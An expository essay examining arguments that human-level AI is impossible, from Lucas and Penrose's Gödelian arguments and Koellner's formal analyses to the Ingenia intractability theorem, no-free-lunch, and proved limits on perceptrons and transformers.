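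In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) wrote that Gödel's theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false", mechanism being the view that minds are machines. In his argument, a mechanist describes a machine that supposedly matches Lucas's mind. Lucas then works out the machine's Gödel sentence, which the machine can't prove but he can see is true, so the machine doesn't match his mind. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, Lucas finds the Gödel sentence of the new machine.

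This is a good answer to Turing's point about beating one machine at a time. A mechanist thinks some particular machine matches Lucas, so Lucas only has to defeat whichever machine the mechanist names. But Lucas still has to show that he can always see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

The theorems apply only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, while an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including 0 = 1. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction. Turing had pointed out in a 1947 lecture that such theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

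### What a person knows about the Gödel sentence

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the main objection in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F proves this conditional as well. To assert G, Lucas would also have to know that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that people can always tell whether a system is consistent as highly implausible, and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

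Even the reasoning that leads to "if F is consistent, then G" doesn't require a human mind. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) traces computer-checked proofs of the incompleteness theorems back to Natarajan Shankar's work in 1986.

People have good reason to think that some systems are consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, using a form of induction that goes beyond those axioms. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) describes a series of ever stronger systems. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and third-order arithmetic proves the same of second-order arithmetic. But a machine that uses second-order arithmetic can prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic just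 as a person can. Lucas's argument therefore works only if people can prove the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, not just the familiar ones.

Koellner's example of a hard case is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. If the hypothesis were false, a calculation in Peano arithmetic could verify a counterexample, which would contradict the new axiom. The system is therefore consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody could tell whether the system's Gödel sentence was true, although the sentence itself could be written down.

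Someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could settle every question of this type, which no Turing machine can do. So if Lucas assumes that people have this ability, he assumes what he set out to prove. Experts have misjudged the systems they invented. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems wouldn't apply to a new system that Church had invented. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent.

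Like formal systems, people may also be unable to consistently assert some truths that others can see. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) denies that formal systems have this blind spot. For each particular proof in Peano arithmetic, arithmetic can prove that the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1. Artemov describes a single procedure that produces all these results, and shows that arithmetic can prove the procedure always works. Given a proof, the procedure finds an upper limit on the complexity of the proof's formulas and uses a definition of truth that works up to that limit. It then shows that every line is true, so 0 = 1 can't be one of them. No definition of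 truth in arithmetic covers all of arithmetic's formulas, so the procedure doesn't prove the single sentence Gödel used to express consistency.

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but thinks his own result is closer to what the mathematician David Hilbert meant by proving consistency. He concludes that his result undercuts Lucas and Penrose. That conclusion seems too strong, because arithmetic still can't prove the general sentence "no proof ends in 0 = 1". Someone has to trust arithmetic's proofs to get from "arithmetic proves every case" to "every case is true", and arithmetic can't justify that trust in general. Artemov also notes that a contrived procedure would pass the same formal test. If it ever received a proof of 0 = 1, it could use the contradiction to derive that there was no such proof. People therefore have to judge informally which procedures count. Putnam's objection holds whether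 or not Artemov is right.

### Penrose's argument

Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His conclusion, as he put it in a later book, was that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truths. An algorithm is sound if it produces only truths. According to Koellner, this conclusion is correct when suitably stated, but mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm without being able to prove that it is sound.

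Penrose thought natural selection unlikely to have produced such an algorithm, because advanced mathematics didn't help our ancestors survive. But general reasoning did help them, and people may have extended it to mathematics. Developers have also trained AI systems that prove old conjectures, without first proving the systems sound, so an algorithm can evidently be good at mathematics even if nobody has verified it.

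The later book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains a more sophisticated argument, which doesn't require anyone to check independently whether F is consistent. Applied to Penrose himself, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Penrose is F, meaning that F proves exactly the mathematical statements that he can establish.
2. Penrose knows that his methods are sound. So if he is F, then F is sound.
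3. Let F′ be F with the added statement "Penrose is F". On the supposition, this statement is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. A sound system is consistent. The Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
5. Penrose has now established that if he is F, then G(F′) is true. F proves everything he can establish, so F proves this as well.
6. F′ includes both that result and the statement "Penrose is F", so it proves G(F′). This contradicts line 4, so Penrose is not F.

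Since F could be any formal system, Penrose concludes that no machine matches his mathematical ability.

In a 1995 review, the philosopher David Chalmers located the error in line 2, arguing that nobody, machine or not, can consistently know that all their own methods are sound. Take the sentence "Penrose will never establish this sentence." If he established it, it would be false. So if he knows that he establishes only truths, he knows that he will never establish it. But that is what the sentence states, so he has just established it. This contradiction arises without supposing that Penrose is F, so the contradiction in line 6 is no reason to reject that supposition rather than the claim to know one's own soundness.

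In 2003, the philosopher Stewart Shapiro found that the argument depends on a troublesome notion of truth. The system F′ contains a statement about what Penrose can establish, so calling F′ sound requires a notion of truth that covers statements about proof and truth themselves. Without restrictions, such a notion leads to paradoxes like "This sentence is false." *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory of truth and provability allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument.

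In another 1995 review, the logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorem. He also doubted that it makes sense to equate mathematicians' thinking with a formal system. Formal systems describe finished proofs, but mathematicians find those proofs by trial and error, analogy and intuition. Feferman considered it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen that conviction.

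According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas Penrose Argument about Gödels Theorem*, Penrose also argues that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. Known quantum effects aren't enough for his argument, because a quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. He therefore proposes that a future theory will include an uncomputable process. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside the brain's cells.

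*A Note on the Lucas Argument* rightly treats whether the brain is a quantum computer as a separate question. Quantum effects could matter in the brain even if the argument from Gödel fails, but there would then be much less reason to think those effects are uncomputable. And if brains do use an uncomputable process, engineers might be able to build an artificial device that uses it too, although the device wouldn't be a Turing machine.

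### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact" and noted that both parts might be true.

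Suppose that some machine lists exactly the statements that people can prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorem, some true statement is missing from the list. Its negation is also missing, because the negation is false and the list contains only true statements. People can therefore neither prove nor refute that statement.

Gödel believed the mind surpasses machines, because he didn't believe in unsolvable problems. He thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But this is a philosophical conviction, and a mechanist can accept that some problems are beyond us. Gödel admitted that the theorems allow a machine to be equivalent to the human mind in mathematics. In that case, he said, the mind would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and people would mistake this inability for boundlessness.

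Koellner points out that the human mind in this debate is highly idealised. It knows every logical truth, although most logical truths have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) likewise sets aside actual minds, "with their limitations and defects". Real mathematicians will only ever prove finitely many theorems, and some program could print them all. A result about the idealised mind therefore wouldn't show that real mathematicians surpass machines.

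### Whether a machine could know that it is one

Logicians have used a formal system called EAT to work out what follows from the usual assumptions in this debate. EAT adds to Peano arithmetic a notion of truth and a symbol K for what an idealised person can prove. Its axioms say that this person can prove all logical truths and everything that follows from what they can prove. They also say that everything the person can prove is true, and that the person can prove that they can prove it. Koellner chose generous assumptions to give Lucas and Penrose the best possible chance.

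William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He and Timothy Carlson also settled how three mechanist claims fare in the system:

| Claim | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the person can prove | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The person knows that some machine does so | Consistent (Carlson, 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that the person knows to be the one | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

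Suppose a person knows that a particular machine, number 17, proves exactly what they can prove. They also know that they prove only truths, so they know that machine 17 is consistent. But machine 17 can't prove its own consistency, so the person can prove something the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.

Someone who knows only that they are some machine doesn't face this problem, because they don't know which machine to call consistent. Similarly, a person can know that one of a thousand lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Koellner thinks that people who believed they had refuted mechanism probably overlooked this distinction. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had reached much the same conclusion informally in *God, the Devil, and Godel* (1967), where he argued that he might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

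In these results, "knowing" means having a mathematical proof. A person could still have good evidence that a program matches their mathematical ability, such as many years of it giving the same answers they do. Developers could also read every line of the program without being able to prove that it is sound. The results therefore don't prevent anyone from building such a program.

They also show only that the axioms of EAT don't refute mechanism. Koellner believes these axioms include every assumption Lucas and Penrose state explicitly in their earlier arguments, but Penrose's 1994 argument needs a broader notion of truth. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) therefore develops another system, DTK, in which truth also applies to statements about truth. It shows that DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but neither half of it. Gödel had hoped that a solution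 to the paradoxes of truth would lead to "a clear proof that mind is not machine". DTK avoids the paradoxes but doesn't provide that proof.

To refute mechanism in this sense, someone would have to show that no machine can list exactly the mathematical truths that people can prove. People's ability to keep adding consistency statements does not show this, because a program can add them too. It can start with Peano arithmetic, add the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then add the statement that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. It can also combine all these systems into one, which has its own Gödel sentence, and continue from there.

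Going further requires exact descriptions of ever longer sequences of systems, and logicians have proved that no program can produce correct descriptions for every stage. A person who could always recognise the correct descriptions would surpass every machine, but nobody has shown that people can do this.

### A theorem about accurate and trusted AI

In a paper first posted in September 2025, the computer scientists Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan used similar reasoning to identify a limit on AI. The original version concerned safe and trusted AI, and the current one refers to accuracy instead of safety. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define their terms as follows:

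- An AI system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system that is accurate and trusted can have human-level reasoning. In the simplest case, the AI system, A, receives a program and answers "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers "always stops", the program enters an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, the program stops immediately.

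The answer "always stops" would therefore be false, so an accurate A never gives it, and the program does stop. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and correctly answer "always stops", but A can't give that answer without making it false. The full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random.

The theorem is correct, but the person's solution depends on the assumption that A is accurate. Without that assumption, the person knows only that the program stops if A is accurate. A could prove that conditional too, so the situation is the same as with Lucas and the Gödel sentence. Panigrahy and Sharan state the assumption and allow it to rest on a proof or on experience, but they also acknowledge that people can be wrong to trust a system.

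Suppose the person had a proof that A is accurate, and A accepted the axioms of the proof and reported whatever followed from them. A would then answer "always stops", and that answer would be false. So to conclude that A is accurate, the person must either use axioms that A doesn't use or rely on other evidence, such as a long record without errors. The theorem doesn't show in either case that the person can reason in a way that no machine could.

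A second AI system that trusts A could also solve the problem, since its answer wouldn't affect what the program does. People would be at the same disadvantage as A if a program depended on their answers. For example, a program could send its question to Alice, loop forever if she replies "always stops", and stop if she replies anything else or doesn't reply within an hour. Alice can't correctly answer "always stops", but A could if it assumed that she is accurate. The advantage therefore belongs to whoever's answer doesn't affect the program. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior, but their definition of human-level reasoning counts only the problems on which the machine does worse.

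Another version of the theorem applies to problems of limited size, which a machine could in principle solve by brute force. A system A is asked whether a certain program stops within, say, a trillion steps. The program runs A on this same question, stops if A answers "no", and otherwise loops forever. If A answered "no" with a few steps to spare, the program would stop in time and the answer would be false. "Yes" would also be false, because the program would then loop forever. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost a trillion steps, but a person who assumes A is accurate can explain in a few lines why the program won't stop in time. This version avoids the objection that a table of answers could handle any problem of limited length, but a second system that assumed A was accurate could give the same short explanation.

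Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that give probabilities, requiring only that each be within 25 percentage points of the true one. The limit applies even with this tolerance. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that stops with at least 99% probability but about which the system must decline to answer.

Neither current AI models nor people are accurate in the strict sense, because both sometimes give false answers. A machine could make fewer mistakes than any mathematician, and the main theorem still wouldn't apply to it. A perfectly accurate machine would fail on the problem built around its own answers, but it could perform virtually any other intellectual task as well as a person. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves say that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

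## Whether learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable

Developers train today's AI systems on examples, so a sceptic can accept that a generally intelligent program is possible and still argue that training will never find it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so their argument doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem or on any special power of the human mind. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like machine by learning from human behaviour.

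### Dr Ingenia's problem

Dr Ingenia can observe people as often as she likes and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each observation is error-free and pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person did in it. The observations come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of things a person might do in situation s.

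Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits such that, for situations drawn from D,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be appropriate. The program therefore only has to beat guessing by a margin of ε(n), and the method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) have to be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they are at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if there are two possible behaviours, only one of them is appropriate, n is 1,000 and d is 1, then the program only has to be right 50.1% of the time, and the method only has to produce such a program once in a thousand attempts.

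Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low on purpose. They even guarantee Dr Ingenia that a suitable program exists. They reason that if her task is intractable under these conditions, building a human-like machine from messy real-world data must be at least as hard.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives samples of a string x of n bits together with a single bit y. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size is right with a probability above

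1/2 + 1/2^(n^c)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 1,000 and c is one half, the second term is about one in three billion. The task is to determine which of the two is true. That sounds easy, since perfection and guessing are so far apart. But a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that a fast method for it would give fast methods, using random choices, for every problem in NP. Hardly anyone believes such methods exist.

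The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K equal to k.
3. Test the program that M returns on new samples. Do this many times, since M may often fail, and keep the best score.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly return at least one program that clearly beats guessing. If no program of that size beats guessing, M can't return one that does.
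5. The best score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts its intractability. So there is no such M.

Cryptography makes this result less surprising. Suppose a device encrypts each message with a secret key and displays one bit of the coded text. A short, fast program inside the device computes that bit correctly every time. To anyone without the key, the bits look like coin tosses, and if the code is good, no feasible method can learn to predict them from examples.

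Such cases are hard because of the time needed to find the program, although van Rooij and colleagues also list the number of samples among the astronomical requirements. Suppose the right program has at most a million bits, and Dr Ingenia would accept errors in 1% of situations. The probability that a program with a higher error rate would get through 70 million random examples without a mistake is below 0.99^70,000,000. This is so small that, even with about 2^1,000,001 programs to consider, almost certainly none with a higher error rate would get through. So 70 million examples would be enough for someone who could try every program, but nobody could try that many.

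### From arbitrary data to human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They write that such systems will be "off by light-years" however much they improve. They also rule out building abilities separately and then joining them, because if both steps were feasible, the whole task would be too.

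Guerzhoy published a refutation in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had printed the original paper. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no feasible method can learn from every distribution that a fast program can generate. That doesn't rule out a method that can learn from the particular distribution that people produce.

As an argument about people, the proof fails at the step where it gives M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, because those samples could come from the encryption device. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still be hopeless at breaking codes.

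The definition of AI-by-Learning also doesn't mention people. If the proof could be applied to human behaviour just by calling D "human behaviour", it could also be applied to photograph labels by calling D "labels for photographs", and it would imply that ImageNet is unlearnable. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network's five best guesses included the right category for about 85% of new photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

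Guerzhoy's simplest example is telling bright pictures from dark ones. A program can add up the brightness of all the pixels in a picture and compare the total with a cut-off, which it estimates from labelled examples. After 1,000 examples, it can get the next picture wrong only if that picture is the brightest dark one or the darkest bright one of the 1,001, so the chance of an error is at most 2 in 1,001. Yet the Ingenia theorem, as its discoverers interpret it, would imply that this task is infeasible.

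The low standard makes the conclusion easy to test on human behaviour too. Suppose the situation is a page of English, the behaviour is the next character the writer typed, and only that character counts as appropriate. Guessing at random among 26 letters and a space is right one time in 27, while a program that always predicts a space is right about one time in six. A single line of code therefore meets the low standard for this kind of behaviour, although Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even that standard.

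They could answer that typing is too narrow, and that they meant the full range of human behaviour. A program might then have to do much better than guess before anyone would call it human-like. But they also say that AI systems fail by being wrong in exponentially many situations, and a system can be wrong that often and still perform very well. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits. A system that gave a bad answer to one in a million of them would be wrong about 10²⁹⁵ times, and so would a very careful person.

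### Why the proof is hard to repair

Guerzhoy regards the need to describe human-like behaviour mathematically as a fundamental barrier to repairing the proof, and it is hard to overcome. If the description allows every distribution, it covers encryption devices as well as people. The theorem becomes false if the description allows only the distribution that people actually produce, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists, and so there is a method that ignores the data and immediately prints that program. Nobody knows which method that is, but the problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, known or unknown. A repaired proof would have to define a range of possible human behaviours that is wide enough to be hard to learn but excludes what no human does.

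A sceptic might instead look for a part of human behaviour that machines can't learn, but it would have to matter to whether they can do people's work. Some human behaviour is certainly unlearnable without mattering in this way. Suppose Alice answers every message with one bit of its encrypted form, using a key that only she knows. She can do this with pencil and paper if she is patient, and no machine could learn to imitate her from examples. But another person couldn't either, and nobody would deny that person general intelligence for that. Guerzhoy objects that nobody knows how to define a part of human behaviour that meets both conditions.

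Perhaps the best defence of the theorem is that human thought is so general that its distribution is arbitrary after all. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that, with pen and paper, people can in principle compute anything computable. But they need the instructions to do this, and a computer can also follow arbitrary instructions without having to learn each program from examples of its results. Working out hidden instructions from their results is a different ability, which people don't have in general.

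The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning method suit some data better than others. Many image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same small filter to every part of a picture. If such a network learns to recognise an ear in the top left corner, it will also recognise one in the middle, which helps with photographs but would be useless for coded messages. An impossibility proof has to cover every bias a developer might build in, including those that happen to suit human behaviour very well.

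Van Rooij hasn't changed her conclusion. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which announces a later paper by her and Guest, quotes her as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The announcement refers to their earlier research and doesn't answer Guerzhoy. Her advice that psychologists shouldn't use AI systems in place of human participants may still be sensible, because it requires only the much weaker claim that current systems differ from people in ways that would distort an experiment.

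### Why no method learns best in every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows why inductive bias matters so much. If every possible way of labelling the data is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen.

Three points, a, b and c, are enough to demonstrate it. Each point is labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of a and b and has to predict the label of c. The table compares a learner that always predicts the same label as b with one that always predicts the opposite.

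| a | b | c (unseen) | Predicts the same as b | Predicts the opposite of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases. Any other learner would be too, because whichever labels it is given for a and b, c is 0 in one possible labelling and 1 in the other.

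The real world isn't an average over all labellings, so this result doesn't rule out a general learner, although people sometimes take it to. Suppose the three points are consecutive days and the label is whether it rained. If the weather is the same as the day before 70% of the time, the learner that copies b is right 70% of the time and its opposite is right 30% of the time. When there are many points, nearly all the labellings in the average have no pattern, just as almost all long strings have no short program that produces them. If a learner does badly on these labellings, no other learner could be expected to do better.

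The theorem applies to people too, as does Landgrebe and Smith's argument about changing data. A human scientist's predictions, averaged over every possible world, are no better than chance. Scientists do learn, so the world must have regularities that suit human biases, and engineers can look for biases that suit the same regularities.

The Ingenia theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is a stronger result than the no-free-lunch theorem, which depends on worlds without patterns. It shows that finding a program to predict the data can still take too long even when a program of limited length may predict them perfectly. Both theorems have the same weakness as arguments against general AI, because the cases in which every learner fails may be ones that neither people nor machines ever need to handle.

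### Whether evolution found something intractable

Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks producing human-like intelligence is intractable must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He prefers to doubt that P and NP differ, which is only somewhat unusual among experts. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that the two differ.

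The alternative, that evolution faced an easy case of a hard problem, has some support. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post from June 2026, distinguishes the formal conjecture, which was still open, from the everyday idea that people can quickly find whatever they can quickly check. According to the post, AI and other advances already bring most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes stay secure. If that is right, many useful problems are easy in practice even though code-breaking isn't, and producing intelligence could be one of them even if P does not equal NP.

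The other half of the dilemma, that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, is easier to examine with numbers. Cotra estimates that evolution used 10⁴¹ operations. If each operation tested a new design, which is a generous assumption, evolution made about 2¹³⁶ tries. A blind search of that size could expect to find a design in which roughly 136 bits had to be exactly right. The human genome holds about six billion bits. Most could be different without harm, and many different genomes would produce an intelligent creature, but it is hard to believe that 136 bits are enough to specify a brain.

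The obvious explanation is that evolution keeps small improvements and builds on them instead of searching blindly. This works only if designs slightly better than the current one are fairly easy to find. Training a neural network depends on the same condition. The condition may not hold for every kind of machine, but if it held for brains, there is at least one feasible way to produce intelligence.

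A sceptic can instead appeal to the anthropic principle, a possibility Guerzhoy himself mentions. Creatures that wonder how intelligence arose can exist only where it did arise, so they would find it in their own past however unlikely it was. This doesn't help very much if we consider only the observable universe. If each of its 10²² stars had a planet where evolution ran for as long as on Earth, the number of tries would rise by a factor of about 2^73, and a blind search could then find about 209 bits. But if the universe is infinite and conditions vary enough from place to place, anything with a probability above zero happens somewhere, so a low probability can't rule the explanation out.

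There is still some evidence against it. The anthropic principle accounts only for luck that observers needed in order to exist. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent behaviour also evolved in lineages outside human ancestry. Octopuses solve problems and learn from experience, and their last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. Crows, on another branch, make tools. People would exist whether or not these animals were intelligent, so if complex learning required an astronomical fluke, we should expect not to find it in them. This evidence doesn't cover whatever separates people from other apes, which evolution produced only once as far as anyone knows, so a sceptic could still argue that the luck was needed for that last step.

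Van Rooij and colleagues could also reply that evolution never solved Dr Ingenia's problem. She has to match the behaviour of people who already exist, using samples of it. Evolution had no such target, so whatever it produced would have counted as success. They could therefore hold that evolution was feasible but that copying its results from data isn't. But developers of general AI don't have to copy human behaviour either, as long as their machine does intellectual tasks as well as people do.

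Children are a closer match to Dr Ingenia's problem. Within about two decades, they learn to speak and behave like the people around them, largely by watching and joining in. They start with strong inborn biases, but the genome that carries those biases would fit in less than a gigabyte. Children therefore show that learning from human behaviour can be feasible. To maintain that machines can't do it, a sceptic would have to argue that no developer could find biases as good as a child's or make up for worse ones with more data and computation. That may be true, but the Ingenia theorem gives no reason to think so.

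### A learning problem that mathematics can't settle

In *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a problem for which the standard axioms of set theory don't determine whether learning is possible. Using a sample drawn at random from an unknown distribution, which gives all its probability to finitely many points, a learner has to name a finite set that contains nearly all the probability.

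If the points are whole numbers, this is easy. The learner names the set of all whole numbers up to the largest it has seen. After 99 draws, the chance that the next number is larger than all of them is at most 1 in 100, so the set almost certainly contains most of the probability.

With real numbers between 0 and 1, the same trick fails, because there are infinitely many real numbers below any positive one. Whether another trick works depends on how many real numbers there are. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the real numbers have a different ordering, in which all the numbers before any given one can be put in a list with a first, a second, a third and so on. The learner finds the number in its sample that comes latest in this ordering, goes through the list of that number's predecessors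 until it has passed all the others in the sample, and names everything up to that point, which is a finite set. Two of the sampled numbers determine this set, so after 199 draws the chance that the next number falls outside it is at most 2 in 200.

No method can solve the learning problem if there are far more real numbers than the continuum hypothesis allows. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the usual axioms of set theory neither refute nor imply this hypothesis. The axioms also allow enough real numbers to make the problem unlearnable, so they leave open whether the learner can succeed.

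Even for this problem, that isn't a proof of impossibility, since the axioms don't imply that learning fails. The result also depends on numbers with infinitely many digits and on a learner that need not be a computer program. Nobody can write down the special order that the learner uses, or program it. A computer that stores each number in 64 bits can distinguish only 2^64 of them, so the learner can name that whole finite set and be right every time. That answer would be useless, but a more useful requirement, such as a limit on the size of the set, would raise ordinary questions about time and data, which don't depend on how many real numbers there are.

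## Limits on machines that have been proved

Mathematicians have proved many narrow limits on machines, although arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the difficulty of learning haven't shown that general AI is impossible. Some of these limits apply to only one design, such as a network with a single layer of adjustable weights, and others apply to every computer. A limit counts against general AI only if people aren't subject to it and engineers can't get around it.

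### Perceptrons and parity

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It computes fixed features of its input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights and the threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what such a network can do when each feature depends on a limited number of inputs.

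One thing it can't do is compute parity, which means telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and suppose that the only features are the inputs themselves. If their weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the perceptron is right in every case only if:

- 0 ≤ t, because the answer is "no" when both inputs are off
- a > t and b > t, because the answer is "yes" when only one input is on
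- a + b ≤ t, because the answer is "no" when both inputs are on

Adding a > t and b > t gives a + b > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work. Some weights do work if the perceptron has another feature, which is 1 only when both inputs are on. With a weight of −2 for that feature and 1 for each input, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. But computing the new feature requires looking at both inputs at once.

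Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one of its features depends on all of them. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, so if a perceptron computes it, averaging its totals over every reordering of the inputs still gives the right answers. The averaged total is a polynomial in the number of inputs that are on, and its degree is at most k, the largest number of inputs that any feature inspects. As the number of inputs that are on rises from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree at most k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

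People largely share this limit. Nobody can tell whether a page has 100 dots or 101 without counting. Minsky and Papert also proved that it is difficult for perceptrons to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two similar spirals, one made of a single line and the other of two, and most readers have to trace the lines with a finger to tell which is which.

A network with more layers can compute parity by combining two inputs at a time. With eight inputs, the first round gives four results, the second gives two, and the third gives the answer. For each pair, one unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the next layer subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers already knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgment" that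 extending their work to networks with several layers would be sterile, but they didn't claim to have proved anything general about such networks.

Many people nevertheless took the book to show that all neural networks were a dead end. In a 1996 history of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs could be interpreted in other ways, and that this interpretation became official because the rival symbolic approach was gaining money and authority. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to any weight in any layer would affect the network's error. They used it to train networks to compute parity. The 1969 theorem is still true, but hardly anyone now builds the kind of network it applies to.

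### What a transformer can do in a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, set when developers build it, and each layer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. A single pass can therefore perform only a fixed number of operations one after another, however long the text is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, if the model stores its numbers with realistic precision, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, gates that compare a count of their inputs with a threshold, and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a version of the limit in which logical formulas that use "for all", "there exists" and "for most" about positions in the text can express anything a pass can compute.

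TC0 is weak, but it includes parity, multiplication and sorting. It probably doesn't include tracking the cups in a shell game. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a text lists a series of swaps, such as "second and fourth". Unless TC0 is much larger than complexity theorists believe, no transformer can work out the final order in one pass for lists of every length.

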